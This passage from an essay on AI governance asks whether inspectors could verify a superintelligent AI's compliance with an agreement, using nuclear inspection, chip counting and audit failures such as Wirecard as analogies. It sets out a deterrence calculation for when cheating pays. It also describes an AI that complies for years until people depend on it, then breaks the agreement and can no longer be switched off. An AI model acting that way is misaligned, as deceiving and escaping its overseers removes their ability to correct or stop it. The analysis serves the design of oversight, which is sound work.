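Inspectors could also treat a refusal as a violation. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can already presume a violation when a country does not cooperate. If EY had applied the same rule to Wirecard's trustee, a missing bank statement would have been enough to stop the audit. Under this rule, an AI would gain nothing by blocking an inspection to leave the evidence ambiguous.

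No published proposal combines these pieces into an agreement with a superintelligence. The combination is an inference from work on governments, chips and mathematics, and nobody has tested it even on a small scale.

### The case that it could not

The opposing argument is that physical checks cover only the means of cheating that people already know about. Inspectors can count chips from known factories and put meters on known cables, but they cannot list technologies that have not been invented. The missing million chips show how hard the task is even when the only opponents are human and the hardware comes from a few companies.

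A superintelligent AI could also comply for years while people came to rely on it to run the electricity grid, repair the meters and write the inspectors' software. Each step would save money and raise q in the common-cause formula. By the time the AI broke the agreement, the channels might still be documented as separate even though they depended on it.

Deterrence would be weaker too. If the AI gains G by cheating undetected and loses L if humans catch it, cheating is worthwhile on average when the chance of escape times G exceeds the chance of detection times L. With the three independent channels in the example, G would have to be more than 999 times L. With a 5% common cause, about 19 times would be enough. An AI that expected to gain permanent control of its future might value success far more than that. It would also have little to fear from detection if humans could no longer switch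 it off, whereas Parmalat and Wirecard collapsed within days of the banks' answers becoming public.

The case against an independent channel is more convincing for an AI that already runs networks and factories, because humans would then have no record the AI hadn't helped write, and mathematics can't supply one. The case for a limited channel seems better for an AI that still runs only on chips that inspectors have counted, at a few known sites, because the inspectors would have fewer places to search and could still cut the power. Both judgments go beyond the evidence, which comes from AIs that people can still switch off. They suggest that inspectors should set up the channel early, and that people should keep operating it themselves even after the AI could do the job more cheaply.
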